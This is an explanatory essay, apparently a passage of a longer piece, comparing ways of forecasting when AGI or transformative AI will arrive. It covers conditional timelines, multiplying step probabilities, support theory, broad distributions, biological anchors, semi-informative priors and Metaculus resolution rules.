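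The advantage of this anchor is that the forecast depends less on the required uplift, which nobody knows. The full model puts it at 32 in the median case, but using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters more, and measurements of it vary widely. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thinks these are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the wait is 44 months. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the forecasters suspect that the employees overestimate it.

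The third anchor relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It also uses a guess at how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, but it also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

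Each author weights the three anchors and combines them into one distribution. The anchors produced similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. But this is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. The same people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values. A mistake in the shared parts of the model, such as the growth of computing power, would also affect all three dates.

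The final forecasts for the Automated Coder still differ. Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, with a 90th percentile of April 2030. Halstead's median is January 2029, with a 90th percentile of 2050, and Lifland's is January 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2070. All three assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so even the forty years between Lifland's median and 90th percentile reflect doubts about the technology and the model, not the possibility of wars or treaties.

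### What the condition covers

In their August 2026 update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that they had not been very clear about whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what was technically feasible. Their supplementary documents implied that they adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but in practice they had not thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make all future forecasts conditional on the fastest feasible pace, which they consider more informative than trying to account for how likely different levels of slowdown are.

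The ambiguity could have had a large effect. In the earlier worked example, a 30% chance of a four-year delay reduced the probability of arrival within five years from 50% to 36%. Two authors who agreed about both the technology and the war could have published those two figures, and readers would have thought they disagreed about AI.

It is still unclear which disruptions the condition excludes. A recession that cut investment in data centres would make progress slower than the technology allows, but the project's models already include slower growth in investment. The wording also changes. The November 2026 forecast assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown", and a war over Taiwan would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI, although the forecast is probably meant to exclude it.

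Past setbacks also make it harder to leave disruptions out of a forecast, because any historical growth rate includes their effects. The April 2025 forecast assumed no pandemic, but METR's series begins in 2019 and includes one, so a trend fitted to the whole period may slightly understate the fastest feasible pace. The project gives more weight to the faster trend since 2024, which reduces this problem but leaves fewer data points.

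The AI Impacts surveys also set a condition, asking researchers to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. This rules out a nuclear war, but it is less clear whether it rules out a law that limits the size of AI training runs, since most of science would carry on as before. One respondent might allow for such a law in their forecast while another leaves it out, and the published median would combine their answers.

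### Adjustments by hand

A simulation includes only the uncertainty that its builders put into it. Members of the AI Futures Project therefore treat their model's output as a starting point and adjust it by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's adjustments moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His 10th percentile was 2027.5.

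His main reasons were that the model probably had limitations and mistakes he didn't know about, and that a shortage of training data might hold progress back more than the model allowed for. He based the first reason on experience. For the April 2025 forecast he had also chosen a later date than the model's, and by December he thought the later date looked more accurate. Meanwhile, the project had found a bug in the old code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The bug had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

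Halstead made a similar correction in August 2026. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. The change doubles the chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2035, from about 10% to 20%.

A one-in-eight chance of a permanent ban would have had almost the same effect, since multiplying 70% and 90% by seven-eighths gives about 61% and 79%. Readers couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether Halstead was worried about a ban or about the model. His explanation shows that it was the model, and the forecast is still conditional on the fastest feasible pace. The name "all-things-considered" is misleading because he deliberately left out some of the things most likely to cause a delay.

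Forecasters adjust in different directions. Kokotajlo largely accepted the model's date in August, moved it one month earlier and became slightly more confident, because the three anchors agreed and progress was running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

These corrections are hard to check. Lifland publishes the adjustments he considered, but no calculation shows that unknown mistakes justify a correction of a year and a half rather than six months or five years. Omitting the corrections would be worse, because that would mean assuming the model had no mistakes. The project leaves out political events because there is little data for estimating them. But its allowance for unknown mistakes also rests mostly on judgement, so a lack of data cannot be the whole reason for treating the two differently. The better reason is that passing a law is a government's choice, unlike whether the model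 is right.

### When "could" becomes "will"

People easily mistake a forecast of what could happen for a forecast of what will happen. The condition is usually in a caption or in brackets, and people tend to drop it when they repeat the date. The November 2026 update states the assumption of no deliberate slowdown in its summary but leaves it out of its full title, according to which it looks as if rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

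The word "could" is ambiguous in forecasts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some of Anthropic's statements about when it would have very powerful AI used phrases such as "we expect", which suggest a probability above 50%, while others used "could", which might mean only about 25%. In Anthropic's statements "could" expresses a lower probability, whereas in a forecast of what is technically feasible it means that the probability depends on an assumption.

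One reply is that forecasters should state the condition more prominently, as the blogger thezvi does in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says separately that timelines will be longer if AI companies or governments act together to limit the pace. Readers can then combine the forecast with their own view of how likely such action is.

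A forecast that leaves disruptions out works well for a government with the power to slow AI down, but it is less helpful for one that has to take the pace of AI as given. A small country planning its university places for the 2030s has no influence over training runs in California or a war in the Taiwan Strait. It needs to know when the AI will actually arrive. If forecasters give only the conditional date, the country has to estimate the chance and length of every disruption itself, probably with less knowledge of the subject than they have.

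Forecasters also cannot fully separate technology from politics. Governments are more likely to restrict AI after it has done something alarming, which may happen sooner if capabilities grow faster. The condition of no disruption may therefore be most likely to fail in the futures where AI progresses fastest. If companies pause because of a published forecast, the forecast will have helped make its own condition false, which also makes it harder to score.

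### Uncertainty about the form of the model

Another objection is that the simulated ranges can appear to cover more uncertainty than they do. Drawing thousands of values for each attribute produces a smooth, broad curve, but every run uses one of the few forms of growth that the authors wrote down. If the true form is not among them, more runs will not help.

The faster-than-exponential form in the April 2025 model shows how much can depend on such a choice. Each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the last, and the simulation did not vary this figure. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, no matter how short it was at the start or how long a horizon the superhuman coder needs.

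As a result, the required time horizon, about which Lifland was extremely uncertain, has little effect on the forecast. Raising it from one month to 1,200 years adds 62 months if growth is exponential, but only 13 under the faster form. The 10% reduction in doubling time has a large effect. Lifland's median requirement would take 51 months to reach if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, and 28 months if each were 15% shorter. The fixed starting point of 15 minutes matters much less, since an error of a factor of two in METR's estimate would change the date by only 4.5 months, the length of the initial doubling.

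Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons to expect faster growth. Time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months over the whole period since 2019. They also thought that for a human, moving from one-month to two-month projects requires less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. Neither reason supports a steady 10% reduction in particular. The recent acceleration might be a one-time shift to a faster exponential, perhaps because companies had begun training AI to act as agents. And long projects could be harder for an AI that learns from examples than for people, because far fewer examples exist of year-long projects than of one-hour tasks.

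The *AI Futures Model* includes an argument that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite. Whether this follows depends on what the horizon measures. As Lifland and Jurkovic themselves noted in 2025, METR counts how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than a human. An AI could beat every human at ten-year projects and still fail at most of them, in which case its horizon would be finite.

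Lifland accepted part of this criticism in May 2025. He made the size of the reduction uncertain, which moved the median of the time-horizon model by only about one month, and gave faster growth a greater chance of starting as horizons lengthened. A new treatment of diminishing returns to research, which changed the structure of the model, moved the median by 13 months. Together, all the changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the 90th percentile from 2039 to 2052. The new model of December 2025 changed the forecast by several more years, again mainly because its authors had reconsidered how progress works.

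In the project's defence, the original ranges were wide enough to contain these revisions. Lifland's first 80% interval from the time-horizon model ran from 2025 to 2039, which includes the later median of 2032. The uplift anchor has also made the forecasts less dependent on the disputed form of growth. The remaining disagreement is about whether a modeller's intuition can make up for forms that nobody has written down. Lifland tries to do this by adjusting for unknown mistakes, but the adjustment moves the median later as well as widening the range, so it gives less protection if AI arrives earlier than forecast.

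Such a mistake may already have appeared. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The inference is uncertain because METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was a guess. If the 1.7 figure is roughly right, the model predicted too little acceleration, and Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments in August moved their forecasts further in the wrong direction.

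## Listing the events and multiplying their probabilities

A forecaster can account for wars and laws by listing everything that has to go right by a given date, estimating a probability for each item, and multiplying the probabilities. The fullest example of this approach for AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, while the contest's judges put it between about 10% and 45%.

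### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean that such systems must be at work on a large scale by 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, which must cover the computing, a share of the training, and a robot body if the job needs one. An AI that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it took a very large amount of computing to run. They call a system that meets these conditions "transformative AGI" and think it is fairly likely to arrive by 2100.

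They had two main reasons for breaking the question up. People who argue about AI timelines tend to trade sweeping statements, whereas a list lets them find the step on which they disagree and put in their own number. They also think that intuition underestimates how far a long series of requirements lowers the odds. The rule they use is

P(all ten steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

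and so on to the tenth step.

| Step | Probability by 2043, given the earlier steps | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Threshold |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | Threshold |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% | Threshold |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | Threshold |
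| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Threshold |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Derailment |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | Derailment |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | Derailment |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Derailment |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | Derailment |
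| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The last column is not in the essay. The derailments are risk events, and the thresholds are uncertain attributes, such as the cost of running an AGI, in the form of yes-or-no questions. The two groups contribute very unequally to the result:

derailments: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 38%

thresholds: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 1.1%

If nothing could derail progress, the estimate would be 1.1% instead of 0.4%. A forecaster who left out disruptions, as the AI Futures Project does, but accepted the other five probabilities would therefore be almost as pessimistic. The list includes wars and pandemics, but the estimate is low mostly because of doubts about technology and cost.

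### How a range becomes a single probability

The lowest number in the table, 16%, comes from two broad distributions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ basic calculations a second. On the best chips of 2023, that much computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost has to fall about 100,000-fold.

They are very unsure how much computing an AGI needs. They consider ten levels, most of them a factor of ten apart, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing or less to 100,000 times as much or more, and give each level a 10% chance. For hardware, they give a 50% chance that computing per dollar improves about tenfold, 40% for a hundredfold, 6% for a thousandfold and 2% for ten-thousandfold or more. With a tenfold improvement, only the lowest level of need brings the cost below $25. Each further factor of ten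 brings in one more level. The probability of success is therefore

0.50 × 10% + 0.40 × 20% + 0.06 × 30% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 16%.

An estimate can depend heavily on where a forecaster divides a range into success and failure. On their figures, several combinations of need and hardware cost exactly $25 an hour, and they count these as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the 16% to about 25%, because each combination covers a wide range of possible costs. The final answer would still be only 0.6%.

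The 46% for chips and power comes from a similar calculation. They consider seven equally likely levels of need, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to more than a billion. They give industry a 98% chance of meeting the lowest need and a less than 1% chance of meeting the highest, and the average over all seven levels is 46%. The table presents this as an event, "Production grows massively", but most of the doubt is about how much production an AGI would require.

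The derailment factors also depend on how close to the 2043 deadline AGI would otherwise arrive. The 95% factor for depressions assumes one severe depression every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and a 50% chance that it would push AGI past 2043. The 50% is high because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years before then, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the deadline. If the technology were likely to be ready by 2030, the same depression would usually not delay AGI past 2043. Someone who replaces their technical estimates with more optimistic ones should therefore raise the derailment factors as well.

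### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten steps a 70% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that every step depends on one unknown, such as whether present methods are good enough. If they are, each step has a 90% chance. If they are not, each has a 50% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. Taken alone, every step still has a 70% chance. But the chance that all ten succeed is

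0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ = 17.5%,

which is six times as high.

Multiplying conditional probabilities still gives the right answer, provided that the forecaster updates the probabilities after each success instead of using 70% for all ten steps. Success at the first step makes it more likely that present methods are good enough, so the second step has a 76% chance. The third has an 81% chance, and the tenth has about 90%. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 17.5%.

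Dependence can also lower the probability that every step succeeds. Two steps with a 70% chance each will both succeed 49% of the time if they are independent, but only 40% of the time if they never fail together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some dependence of this kind. They expect progress towards AGI to make war and regulation more likely, because rival governments would fear for their security and workers for their jobs.

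They also allow for dependence between events that raises the combined probability. They estimate a 51% chance that there will be enough wafers and a 57% chance that there will be enough power. If the two were independent, the chance of having enough of both would be 29%. But an AGI that needs few chips also needs little power, so they pair each level of need for wafers with the matching level for power, which gives 46%.

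### Objections to the list

Critics doubt that the technical steps are separate. Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and more capable robots may all be parts of one trend, and progress in one can make up for slow progress in another. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by calculating the chance that all five are above their own averages. If the quantities are independent and follow bell-shaped curves, the true chance is 50%, but this method gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

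Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they multiplied conditional probabilities, some of which are very different from their unconditional ones. For example, they would expect far fewer chip factories in a world that was not on course for AGI. This answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but not the example of the sum. Even after four of the quantities have come out above average, the fifth has only a 50% chance of doing so, yet the sum may be high enough without it. The method therefore also depends on whether each step is necessary. Within the step on running costs, they let efficient software make up for expensive chips, but they don't let savings from very cheap computing offset the cost of an expensive robot, although both come out of the same $25.

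Another complaint is double counting. The essay uses the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence that AI lacks the right algorithms, and its authors cite it again to defend their doubts about fast learning. If a shortage of computing power also held the cars back, the same slow progress would support three separate low estimates. Critics made the same complaint about the derailments, since wars and depressions can help cause each other. The authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent to them, and that they had estimated the probability of each derailment assuming the others did not happen.

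The dispute about derailments has a limited effect on the final answer, which would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7% even if the derailments overlapped as much as possible. Every future with a derailing pandemic, depression or AI-caused delay would then also have a derailing war and derailing regulation, and the chance of avoiding them all would be 70% instead of 38%. Double counting among the thresholds could matter much more, because they account for most of the low result.

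A subtler objection concerns the order of the list. If the steps are in chronological order, all five technical steps have succeeded before the derailments begin, so there is little left to derail. The authors confirmed that they meant a logical order, in which they first estimate the chance of success without derailments and then the chance of avoiding them. To be consistent, a forecaster must then judge whether a war would stop progress in a world that is otherwise on track. By assumption, that world is on course to build vast numbers of chips, perhaps in many countries, so an invasion of Taiwan might do less damage than it would today. The authors accepted that their estimate for war might give too much weight to the present concentration of chip factories in Taiwan.

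The list is also one-sided, since it includes five events that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward. One critic proposed three: an international race like the one to the Moon, a boom in investment, and an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific discoveries. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on track, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Adding this to the original calculation raises the result from 0.4% to about 14%. Even with a 1% chance for each, the result would be about 3%.

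The authors called this a reasonable addition and said that they had not explicitly given such events any probability. However, 5% may be too high. In most futures where the technical steps fail on the authors' numbers, they fail by so much that a boom that saved five years would not be enough. A depression could make AGI miss the deadline by delaying it only a year or two, if it would otherwise have arrived just in time.

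### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them into a tiny number. He argues that people who do this don't raise the later probabilities enough after imagining success at the earlier stages, are reluctant to write down numbers close to 100%, and forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. His example was a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives about 2%, but Trump won the nomination the following year.

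One such outcome cannot prove that 2% was wrong, and multiplying stages often works well. Online shops estimate sales by multiplying the share of visitors who look at a product, the share of those who put it in the basket, and the share of those who pay. But a shop can measure each share among the people who reached that stage. Nobody has observed a world in which AGI exists and runs cheaply but robots are still scarce, so forecasters have to imagine one to estimate the conditional probabilities. Sanders has won prizes in forecasting tournaments, which is some evidence of good judgement, although most of the technology questions there were about the next few months or years.

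Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the criticism. They concede that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They checked their list for missing routes and for estimates that ignored the earlier steps. They invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and predict that it will be hard to get above 10%.

The length of the list partly determines whether the probabilities needed for a 10% forecast look excessive. With ten steps, the probabilities must average 79% (as a geometric mean). If a forecaster merged the same requirements into five steps, the average would fall to 63%, and with two steps to 32%. The forecast is 10% in each case, but a reader who is uncomfortable with several figures near 80% may readily accept two near 30%.

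### Support theory

Psychologists have studied why a list changes people's estimates. According to *support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. When people compare a hypothesis A with an alternative B, the theory gives their judgement as

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

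where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that each description brings to mind. Splitting A into its components usually increases its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid.

In one experiment, participants put the share of deaths in the United States from natural causes at 58% on average. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, when participants judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately. About nine in ten deaths were in fact natural, so listing the causes made the estimate for natural deaths more accurate and the one for unnatural deaths less accurate.

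Listing events can push an AI forecast in either direction. Suppose a forecaster lists five independent obstacles and gives each a 20% chance of preventing AGI by some date. The chance of avoiding them all is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Another forecaster lists five independent routes to AGI, such as larger versions of present models, a new learning method or a government crash programme, and gives each a 20% chance of success by that date. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten items on each list, the chances would be 11% and 89%.

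Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their result is much lower than their intuition would have suggested. They take this as a sign that making the list corrected a mistake. The low result could also be the effect that Tversky and Koehler describe, since most of the list consists of ways to fail. It would be useful to make a second list, of ways to succeed, and compare the two answers. The comparison wouldn't show which list was right, but it would show how much the forecast depended on the choice of list.

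### The technical steps since 2023

Later evidence is most relevant to the 60% for algorithms. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed to tasks that had resisted AI for years, including driving, walking and reading medical scans. Since then the time horizons of AI systems on software tasks have grown quickly, which is a reason to raise the 60%. This growth is weaker evidence about the 40% for fast learning, because an AI can attempt thousands of programming problems at once and check the answers automatically. The essay was concerned with skills that need slow feedback from the real world, as when a cook bakes a hundred soufflés and improves the recipe after each one.

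Chip production has also grown faster than they expected. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, was earning about $4 billion a quarter from data centres when they wrote, and they considered it aggressive to assume that 50% annual growth would continue. At that rate, quarterly data-centre revenue would have reached about $16 billion by mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) puts it at $89 billion. Revenue is an imperfect measure of wafer production, because prices change too, but their 46% probability now looks low.

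They also doubted that AI would rapidly speed up progress in hardware. If the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and his colleagues inferred is real, it affects several steps at once, because faster research could improve algorithms, reduce the computing power they need and help to design better chips. It would act like the shared unknown in the ten-step example.

Even large changes to these factors would leave the total low. Raising the probabilities for algorithms, fast learning, and chips and power to 100% gives a total of 3.6%, and raising the one for robots as well gives 6%. The total stays low because of the 16% assigned to running costs, which is based on the comparison with the brain. Critics noted that the computers in self-driving cars do about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. If driving uses even 1% of a human brain, the essay's method would imply that it needs at least 10¹⁸, or 10,000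 times as many. The authors replied that self-driving cars still handled unfamiliar situations much worse than people, and that such a low figure was within the very wide range they had allowed.

The strict definition doesn't fully explain the gap between the essay's forecast and more recent ones. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in 2026 imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, four years before the essay's deadline. Removing the robots from the ten-step list and raising the cost limit fivefold to $125 an hour would match the panel's looser definition, but would increase the list's estimate only to about 1%.

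## Putting everything into one broad distribution

A forecaster can draw a single distribution over arrival dates that is wide enough to cover wars, laws, mistaken models and everything else. Unlike a list of obstacles, this gives some weight to the ones the forecaster did not think of. Toby Ord argues for this approach in *Broad Timelines*, published in Forethought's newsletter in March 2026.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

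Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

Ord favors a broad distribution partly because informed people keep disagreeing. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are nearly always wrong. Ord thinks that in such disagreements the other person sees more clearly about half the time.

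The experts' own forecasts are also wide. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and his distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord calculates that the distribution gives a 28% chance during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. He imagines a policymaker concluding from these numbers that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers that a better summary than quoting the median as "4 years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

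Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than combining several experts' views into a mixture of their distributions. The mixture reflects the disagreement between the experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose that three experts have lognormal forecasts with medians of 4, 10 and 25 years, each with a log standard deviation of 1. The middle expert's 80% interval runs from about 3 to 36 years, and the mixture's runs from about 2 to 50.

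Ord calls timelines deeply uncertain but still assigns them probabilities to use in decisions. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, so a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first leaves the book with 80% of its expected value. The uncertainty is still deep in Lempert's sense, since an equally informed person could put the chance at one in two and decide not to write the book.

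### Biological anchors

Ord starts from expert opinion, but two older forecasts derived their wide distributions from models. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation training a transformative AI would take and when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that this approach treats training computation as the biggest bottleneck.

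Nobody could measure the requirement, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ calculations while growing up, and the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed perhaps 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. Other "anchors" between these two came from estimates of how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain and how much training it would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one distribution. She then projected how much computation developers could afford as chips became cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. The forecast follows from

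P(T ≤ t) = P(required computation ≤ affordable computation at time t).

For example, suppose a forecaster spreads probability for the computation required evenly over ten factors of ten, starting from what developers can afford today. If affordable computation grows tenfold every three years, the chance of arrival rises by ten percentage points every three years and reaches 100% after thirty. If each tenfold increase takes six years instead, the same distribution spreads the possible arrival dates over sixty years.

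Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Forecasters have since found better evidence about how much computation is required. The AI Futures Project still compares required with available computation, but it estimates the requirement from the time horizons of actual AI systems, which hardly anyone was measuring in 2020. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still use the comparison with the brain to estimate running costs.

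### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses much less information. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort and computing power has gone into AI research, and that nobody has yet built AGI. (Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.) He then works out the probability this person should give to AGI by a later date.

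The model treats each year as a trial with the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Every failure is evidence that it is low. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v),

where 1/N is the probability the forecaster gave to the very first trial. The number v controls how strongly failures count, and a higher v means that the estimate falls more slowly. In an example from Epoch AI, a forecaster starts at 1/100 and sees a hundred failures. The estimate falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

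The result depends mostly on N. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for such problems, sets N to 2 and v to 1. Under that rule, the researchers at Dartmouth would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson instead looks at how long other ambitious projects took, including 11 scientific and technological efforts with a median of 75 years. He settles on a 1/300 chance for the first year, but accepts anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 and calls all of his arguments for these figures fairly weak.

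With N = 300, v = 1 and 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance that all 16 years up to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

The central estimate rises to 8% if a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years instead of a calendar year, and to 15% if it is defined as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so each calendar year contained many trials. Davidson combined these versions, gave an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

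This method produces a very long tail. In the calendar-year version, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived m years after 2020 is 363/(363 + m), which is 27% after a thousand years. If we knew that the yearly chance of success was 1/364, the figure would be 6%. Most of the tail therefore comes from uncertainty about the success rate rather than from bad luck.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and that this makes the prior useless. Davidson partly avoids the problem by choosing the first-trial probability to match a chance over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years. It then makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year, though the 10% is still a judgement.

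A more serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method doesn't account for how close researchers are to AGI. If we extend the calendar-year version to the end of 2025, the five additional years without AGI reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 16/379 (4.2%) to 11/379 (2.9%). During those years language models went from finishing people's sentences to completing hours of programming work, but the only information this version uses from that period is that AGI did not arrive. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be adjusted with other evidence.

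### Where the risk events go

A single broad distribution does not give a war over Taiwan a separate probability. That possibility is included in the right-hand tail, along with slow research, a high capability requirement and a permanent ban. In his Forethought essay, Ord mentions an invasion of Taiwan and the collapse of an AI investment bubble only as ways the world of 2035 might differ from today's, and he gives no probability for either.

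A long tail has the advantage that it can cover events nobody has listed. If a solar storm destroys the power supply of several large data centres, a forecaster with a long tail has already allowed for a late date, even without having considered solar storms. But this works only if the tail is long enough to cover disruptions as well as technical difficulties. Ord wants forecasts of what will happen, not just what could happen, so disruptions belong in his curve. But some of the forecasts he cites, including those from the AI Impacts surveys, assume no major disruption to scientific activity. A mixture of such forecasts would be wide because of technical uncertainty alone, and Ord would have to widen it further to allow for disruptions such as war.

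The disadvantage is that when one of the events occurs, readers can't tell from the published curve how far to update. Ord's median implies a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038. One reader might assume that this includes a 10% chance of a war that would reduce the probability to 20%. Another might assume a 40% chance of a war that would reduce it to 40%. Both assumptions fit the 50% if the probability without a war is about 53% for the first reader and 57% for the second. If war breaks out, the first reader should move to 20% and the second to 40%. A third reader, who assumes that Ord left the war out, might lower the 50% in advance to account for it and so count it twice.

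This doesn't matter for some decisions. Someone writing a book needs to know only whether it will have time to have an effect, whatever causes the delay. It matters more to someone planning for a late arrival, because the events that Ord presents as features of a later world could also delay AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2035, and that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by then without an invasion and 25% with one. Among the futures in which it has not arrived by 2035, 27% include an invasion. Anyone preparing for those futures should give more thought to a chip shortage than a 20% chance of invasion would warrant.

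Davidson's method can partly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If trials are calendar years, the record since 1956 already includes recessions and collapses in AI funding, so a forecaster who uses it in effect assumes that the future will be about as disrupted as the past. If trials are increases in computation, a war that stopped chip production would reduce the number of trials per year, and a forecaster could calculate how much that lowers the probability.

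### The rules of Metaculus questions

On forecasting platforms, a question's resolution rules determine whether forecasters have to allow for disruptions. One question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast, is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It concerns a single system that can perform a set of specified tasks, rather than a bundle of specialised programs. The answer is the first date on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report describes a qualifying system and its capabilities. If a war delays that report by four years, the answer is four years later, so forecasters have to allow for wars. They also have to allow for secrecy, because a system that a government kept hidden would not count until somebody described it publicly.

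In June 2026 the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028, with the middle half of the probability between November 2026 and March 2032. The date scale ends at 2200, and all later dates share one open category, which held 1.5% of the probability in July 2025. A technology that takes 200 years to develop, a permanent ban and human extinction all fall into this category. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets a higher bar, has a similar category for dates after 25 December 2199, which held 1.7% in February 2025.

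These percentages are small compared with the 10% that Davidson initially reserved for AGI being impossible. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Forecasters also have little incentive to think hard about the last category, because the questions stay open until about 2200 and no one forecasting today will be alive to be penalized for giving it too little probability.

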